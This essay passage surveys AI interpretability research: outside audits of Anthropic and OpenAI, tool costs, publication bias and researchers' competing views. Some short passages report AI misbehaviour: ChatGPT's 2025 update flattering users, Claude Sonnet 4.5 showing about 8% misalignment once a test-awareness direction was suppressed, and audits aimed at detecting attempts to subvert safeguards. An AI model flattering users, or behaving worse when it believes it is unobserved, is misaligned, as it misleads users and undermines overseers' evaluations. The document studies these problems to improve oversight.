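METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has several times reviewed Anthropic's case that its models are safe. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found that several of the supporting claims were weak without further analysis.

In a later, more critical review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They based their conclusion less on evidence about the models' goals, where interpretability should help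 most, than on evidence about the models' abilities.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its argument but could not run interpretability tools on the model. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, so later reviews may be able to test more of the evidence.

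In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assignment, the assessors can use source code, training data, monitoring records and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests.

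Only Goodfire's assignment focuses on model internals. The startup, which sells interpretability tools, will send researchers to monitor training runs and look for the causes of unwanted behaviour. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that their access includes internal signals from training. The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some.

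Critics say the access is too limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that the assignments are narrow and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that Transluce has only six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. He also compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

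Goodfire's business partly supports that comparison. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in summer 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. They considered paying more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. According to IT之家, Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. OpenAI's interest suggests that its existing methods had not fully explained the breaches, but it does not show that Goodfire's tools could. An assessor that hopes to sell to the companies it assesses also has a reason to keep them happy.

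### Software and shared collections of features

Most researchers outside these companies study open models, but they still need software that can save or change activations while a model runs. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda released in 2022, gives many open models a common layout, with a name for each point where a researcher might want to intervene. Code written for one model then needs little change to work on another.

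Software alone does not help someone who can't run the model. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. That is more than ten 80-gigabyte chips can hold. In 2024 Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described a way to share the cost of the hardware. A researcher uses their library, NNsight, to write an experiment on an ordinary computer and send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric. This service, which has funding from the US National Science Foundation, keeps large models loaded and runs many people's experiments on them.

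Training a good dictionary of features is also expensive, so sharing dictionaries saves a lot of repeated work. In 2024 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for the company's open Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia lets people browse such features, see which texts activate them and try changing them. It also hosts the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released, with training code, for several open models.

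A shared collection also influences which questions researchers study. A student can start studying a Gemma feature within minutes, but might need weeks of engineering before studying a similar feature in a model without an SAE. Published findings therefore tend to concern the few models that have good tools, and any fault in a popular collection can affect many papers.

### What the tools cost

Training the SAEs in Gemma Scope took about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B, the middle-sized model of the family. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $450,000 a month. Gemma Scope 2, which covers the later Gemma 3 models, needed about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much. Few universities could afford to build collections this large, but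 anyone can download the finished SAEs for free.

An NLA for a medium-sized model is much cheaper to train. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is about $1,700, not counting the warm start, failed runs or salaries. The main expense is running the NLA, which writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

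A complete reading of a ten-thousand-token transcript would produce five million tokens, or roughly 3.75 million words. At 200 to 300 words a minute, a person would need about 210 to 310 hours to read them, which is five to eight working weeks. Even if the computation were free, auditors would have far more text than they could read without another program to search or summarise it.

The compute that NLAs need also limits where developers can use them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out running one on every token during a reinforcement learning run, though they think SAEs or probes might need little enough compute for this.

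### Which limit applied in each case

A missing method was the main obstacle in only some of these cases.

| Work | Main limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the replies in foreign languages | Method, at least partly | Anthropic had the model and the data, but needed a reason to search for this fault |
| Explaining the misreported tool result | Method | The reply would look the same whether the model was careless or deceptive |
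| Measuring unspoken suspicion | Method, then money | Nobody has a known answer for calibration, and reading more tokens costs more |
| Monitoring a whole training run with NLAs | Money | Each activation requires about 500 tokens of output |
| Experimenting on the largest open models | Money and software | Shared computing and common libraries remove much of the difficulty |
| Reviewing Anthropic's risk report | Permission | The reviewers had only the report |
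| Studying the internals of Claude, GPT or Gemini from outside | Permission | Only the developer and people it admits can record activations |

Outside auditors need both access and method. A closed model's public interface returns only text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens, so an outsider can't use an SAE, an NLA or even a probe on it, and better tools would not change that. But even with full access, METR would not have known how to calibrate an NLA's readings of suspicion, because Anthropic's own researchers don't know how either.

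Researchers can avoid needing permission by studying open models, as long as the findings also apply to closed models. This works well for general questions, such as whether a tool confabulates, but not for an incident like Opus 4.6's replies in Russian, because a fault in one company's data probably caused them.

### Why the published cases are not typical

Companies choose which audit cases to publish, and a case where a tool suggested an explanation that later proved correct makes a much better story than one where it suggested nothing useful. Anthropic builds NLAs and uses them to audit its own models. Its papers describe a few successes in detail, along with general limitations such as confabulation, but give no count of how many odd behaviours the auditors tried to explain, so readers can't calculate a success rate. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs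 succeeded on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Confidentiality also affects which results are published, and it could hide successes as well as failures. The published transcript from the case of the rigged tool leaves out the model's full instructions. According to thezvi, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A tool that exposed a serious weakness in a model might therefore get less publicity than one that explained a harmless quirk.

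To reduce this bias, auditors could first list the behaviours they intend to explain, then use the tools and report the outcome for each one. The list could leave out confidential details and still show how often the tools helped.

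## What researchers say is holding the field back

Interpretability researchers know about failed projects that never became papers, so their judgement could correct some of the bias in the published cases. But their judgement is also biased, because people tend to work on whatever they think the field needs most and then have reasons to defend that choice.

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking interpretability researchers what limits them most, so it is unclear how common each view is. The nearest substitute is the review by Sharkey and colleagues, about 30 researchers from 18 organisations. Apollo Research combined their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a research funder. The contributors did not vote or answer a common question, and the text does not necessarily reflect what any one of them believes. The review concludes that methods need both conceptual and practical improvement,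 which fits almost every position in the debate. The rest of the evidence is arguments by individuals, and the number of essays on each side is a poor guide to how many researchers agree.

### Better instruments

Interpretability researchers often don't know which hypotheses to consider, whereas researchers in a mature science often have two well-defined hypotheses that a single number can decide between. *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a March 2024 note by Anthropic's Olah and Jermyn, compares interpretability researchers to a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy, who would not have considered nuclear reactions.

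Olah and Jermyn recommend looking at detailed data before reducing it to a statistic. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different on a graph. In their own work, a new way of training dictionaries of features looked better on summary statistics, and they realised this was misleading only when they looked at the features. Standard graphs can't show this much detail, so Olah and Jermyn think the field depends on custom interactive displays, much as early chemistry depended on custom glassware.

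To tell a real finding from an illusion, researchers look for a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it. Hooke's drawing of cells passes this test, because a faulty lens can add a flare but not rows of cells. The cells would still be a discovery if he had first examined hundreds of dull objects and not reported them. This is a good reply to the worry about selective publication when researchers are asking whether something exists, but not when they are asking how often a tool works.

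The main objection to relying on striking patterns is that they may not come from what the network learned. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge this problem with saliency maps, which mostly reflect the structure of the photograph. Text can probably mislead in the same way, since sparse autoencoders find readable features even in networks with random weights. Researchers who find a striking pattern therefore still need to run a control experiment.

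In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei writes that he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years of 2025 researchers will have an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably diagnoses problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei's main evidence is the recent pace of progress, but Anthropic had found only about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The known features would then be at most about 3% of them. He accepts that a complete list of concepts and circuits would still leave a gap between theory and practical use. With 2027 a few weeks away, METR is not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from its models. Missing the 2027 goal would not refute Amodei's longer forecast, which runs until 2030–2035.

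In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho compares interpretability tools to the microscope in biology, and expects them to matter more for discovering how networks work than for diagnosis. He argues that biologists have made great progress with imperfect measurements, and that interpretability researchers have far better ones. Ho also guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on interpretability full time, so progress may be slow partly because the field is so small. He admits that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain.

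Ho and Potts draw different lessons from an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users excessively. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off before the release, and Ho thinks better tools might have let them trace that feeling to a cause. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, notes that as far as the public knows, people noticed the flattery in the model's behaviour, found its causes by ordinary analysis and fixed it without identifying any circuit. Potts, a Stanford linguist who strongly supports interpretability, considers its weak record on safety the hardest criticism to answer. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely mainly on adversarial tests of its behaviour for now, while investing in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. The episode neither supports nor refutes Ho's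 claim, which is about what a better tool could have done.

### A theory of abstraction

Wentworth made the original argument for measurement tools, but his research is mainly theoretical. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, he and his collaborator David Lorell identify natural abstraction as the problem that blocks the widest range of alignment plans. A natural abstraction is a summary that very different minds would all end up using because of how the world works.

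Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas in a box. Even if an observer knows almost exactly where each molecule is and how fast it is moving, every collision multiplies the error, so this knowledge soon becomes useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful. A person, an alien and a superintelligent machine would all have to describe the gas with those quantities. If a neural network's concepts are natural in the same sense, researchers could use a theory to work out which variables to look for inside it. They add that engineering tends to work well where the theory is solid, because theory narrows down what to try.

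Researchers have proved some results about summaries of complex systems. For example, information that lasts or spreads must be approximately conserved and appear in many places at once, as when small samples of a gas all give roughly the same energy. But researchers do not yet know what general rules connect the variables in a summary, or how patterns in the training data end up in a network's weights. Interpretability researchers most need an answer to the second question.

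One reader of the update wrote that Wentworth and Lorell jump from a few cases to a general theory, a mistake Francis Bacon attributed to followers of Aristotle. The same reader doubts that concepts such as love and humour, which may depend on the design of human minds, would be natural for an AI. Another thinks Wentworth and Lorell have only understood some toy cases slightly better, and compares the search for a formula for good concepts to a search for the formula for a strong economy.

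If abstractions are natural, Wentworth and Lorell can check their mathematics against many ordinary physical systems, which partly addresses this problem. But success with gases and electronic circuits would not show that a language model's representation of "France" works the same way.

Commenters also discuss how much any theory could explain. One notes that nobody can say intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because too many interactions contribute. A computer simulation gives the right number but no short explanation. Another replies that a rougher explanation might well show why it is not −108°C. A theory of neural networks could have the same limits and still be valuable.

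### Sounder inference

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, published in November 2026, Hu and colleagues argue that better tools have made the gap between seeing a feature and understanding a computation larger and harder to notice. Before claiming to have found a mechanism, they want researchers to ask:

- How much does the result depend on the method of measurement?
- Is the chosen unit, such as a neuron or a feature, the right one?
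- Does the network use the information, or merely contain it?
- What does a component do, beyond affecting the output?
- How do the components depend on each other?
- What stays the same in other networks or conditions?

Neuroscientists learned to separate such questions over decades. For instance, researchers can use activity across much of the visual system to decode the category of an object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

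Neel Nanda gave an example from language models in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it also gave directions for reaching the tower by train to Rome, as if the edit had replaced a record in a database. But an edited model may also answer "Rome" if someone mentions the tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born. Nanda said the edit adds a new record so strong that it drowns out everything else, including the old one. The measurements were correct, but the conclusion that the old record had been replaced went too far. This matters for safety because developers who think they have deleted dangerous knowledge may only have suppressed it, and someone with full control of the model could recover it.

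One objection, which follows from Olah and Jermyn's argument, is that researchers who do not yet know which hypotheses to test may learn more from exploring than from testing each claim strictly. Hu and colleagues allow for this, since they do not expect one study to answer every question or to follow a fixed order. A more serious weakness is that they present no evidence that researchers who follow their principles make faster progress. They show convincingly that faulty inference is common, but not that it is the bottleneck, and several of their questions would be easier to answer with better instruments.

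### Help for the reader

*The Story So Far* and other overviews describe far more features and circuits than a person could examine. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, proposes to train AI assistants to do the examining:

1. Choose a task that requires knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting the result of an intervention or finding neurons that switch a behaviour off.
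2. Train an assistant to do this task on a very large amount of data.
3. Make the assistant pass what it has learned through a channel that people can inspect.

The essay's example is a predictive concept decoder, in which an encoder turns a network's activations into a short list of concepts. A decoder then answers a user's question using only this list, so a person can check what the answer was based on. Training begins with predicting the network's output from its activations on ordinary web text, which provides almost unlimited training data without human labels.

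On this view, a short list of features is useful because people can read it, whether or not it correctly undoes superposition. The essay suggests replacing the list with logical formulas, which could express how concepts are related. Karvonen and colleagues found that the descriptions produced by natural language autoencoders seldom connected a cause with its effect, and formulas might help with that. Developers could also reward the assistant for how well a person does after reading its output.

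*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, aims to let people question or edit an AI system in ordinary language, as a doctor might when using one for help with a diagnosis. It also warns that a model's own explanations are unreliable, so researchers would need to check them against the model's internal mechanisms.

*The Story So Far* points out that a trained interpreter is another black box. It can't explain how it reached its reading, it may miss kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training, and it tends to guess when it is unsure. The readable channel partly addresses this by letting users see which concepts led to an answer. But the encoder remains opaque, and as with natural language autoencoders, a concept could come to mean something different from its label.

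Wentworth and Lorell object more generally to relying on AI for research. They expect that human understanding would still limit progress, because someone has to tell real advances from plausible nonsense. The best answer is to test predictions, since a person can check whether an intervention had the predicted effect without following the AI's reasoning. Such tests work less well for claims about a model's hidden intentions, which are often what the person most wants to know.

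### Usefulness before understanding

Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. By the time of his interview with Wiblin, his view had shifted from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". In late 2025, his team at Google DeepMind explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a major reason for the change. Its researchers spent much of 2024 working on them and found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. But nobody knew how much a given reduction in error mattered, and the researchers think they learned little about whether the tools were useful until they tried them on practical tasks, where simpler methods often did better.

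Some researchers now choose a "proxy task", an objectively scored task that stands in for a future goal they can't yet test. They try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail. They limit exploratory work to about two weeks before they have to find a task that can validate it.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as evidence that partial understanding and a simple tool can be enough. The model's measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8% when a direction related to being tested was subtracted from its activations. Anthropic's researchers had obtained the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. The 8% figure may not be the model's true rate, because subtracting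 the direction may have had side effects.

Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI trained the sparse transformers, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares simple experiments to debugging a program by printing one value at a time, which yields "only a few bits" per attempt. A proper debugger shows many mistaken assumptions at once, including ones the programmer did not know about. Wentworth makes a similar argument about one-bit experiments. Gao also thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

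Gao points to measurable progress. The 2022 circuit for choosing between two names used 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, about 1,700 in total, while his team can explain behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the smaller circuits come from models built to be readable. He also reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers can devise. Gao takes this as a sign of how much room there is to improve, but it could equally mean that the goal is out of reach.

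A reader of Gao's essay argues that full understanding is impossible because AI systems absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold. Even answering one question with certainty, the reader argues, would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that might change the answer. If Gao would accept good but imperfect explanations, the reader sees little difference between his programme and the pragmatic one. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the possible benefit justifies the attempt. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the Alignment Research Center's executive director makes a similarly ambitious bet on mechanistic explanations. ARC's version avoids the reader's first objection because only a program needs to be able to use the explanations.

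Other critics dislike the incentives of the pragmatic approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, from 2026, argues that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that only look at behaviour, yet have to beat them on the same score. The work that survives is therefore the work that raises the score, which may not increase understanding. Nanda's team replies that a task can test understanding directly, for example if investigators have to uncover a planted goal or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

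In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, least of all within ten years. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both can be true, since a field can advance mostly in small steps and still depend on a few discoveries nobody could have planned.

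### Whether there is a short explanation to find

The arguments for better tools, theory and inference all assume that networks contain mechanisms people could describe. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts this. He and a co-author argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to compress the model about a billion times. If that were possible, they suggest, developers could have built a far simpler model to begin with. A short explanation would also have to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

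The size comparison is less convincing than it seems because researchers usually want to explain one behaviour at a time. Just as a large program can contain a short function, Gao's sparse model has a circuit for closing quotation marks with only nine connections. Ho cites examples from ordinary models, including research in which language models add numbers by representing them along a helix and rotating it. Hendrycks could respond by citing DeepMind's 2023 study of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights. After months of work, the researchers identified components involved in one task, but those components performed worse when the question format changed slightly. Some compact mechanisms clearly exist, but nobody has measured what share of a large model's behaviour they explain.

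Hendrycks also thinks the practical benefits have been "roughly nonexistent". Potts disagrees and cites new language model designs that drew on the discovery of induction heads. Part of this dispute is about definitions, since Potts counts informal analysis of networks as interpretability, while Hendrycks is criticising the search for neurons and circuits.

Hendrycks instead favours representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing how smaller parts produce them. He compares it to forecasting the weather without following every molecule. The method still needs tools that read activations, so his argument is more against tools that trace those smaller parts than against interpretability tools in general.

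### Facts, goals and interests

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements, while others depend on what a person wants from interpretability.

| Disagreement | Mainly about | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Do most behaviours have short explanations? | Facts | Explaining a random sample of behaviours, with failures reported |
| Do different networks learn the same natural concepts? | Facts | Comparing networks with different designs and training data |
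| Would sounder inference speed up discovery? | Facts | Giving some teams stricter rules and comparing their results |
| Is an explanation useful if no person can understand it? | Goals | Agreeing on whether the aim is insight or control |
| How soon should research pay off? | Goals, and forecasts about AI | Better forecasts would settle only part of it |

Nanda's team says it wants advanced AI to go well and prefers work that will bring benefits within about ten years, especially in the next two to five. The researchers say their planning method would be less useful to someone who simply wanted to understand networks, though they would still urge that person to test ideas on objective tasks.

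Whether the field needs more researchers also depends on the goal. Ho wants far more people working on interpretability, while Nanda thinks it is probably too popular compared with other work on AI safety. They may agree about how fast interpretability would advance with more people but disagree about what those people would otherwise achieve.

Nearly everyone in the debate recommends something close to their own work. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and its *Intentional Design* presents interpretability as the key to steering how models learn. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage and is investing in startups in the field. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering. The essay on end-to-end assistants also promotes its author's paper on concept decoders. Potts wrote his defence for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised.

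People also choose their research according to what they already believe, so this pattern does not prove bias. Changes of mind can be more informative. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's researchers have moved from sparse autoencoders towards studying geometric structure in activations, which suggests that their confidence in tools does not depend on one method. Nanda's change of mind is more informative, because he helped to found the field and gave up a goal his own team had pursued for years. But a reader of his team's announcement observed that the new approach suits a large company's laboratory particularly well.
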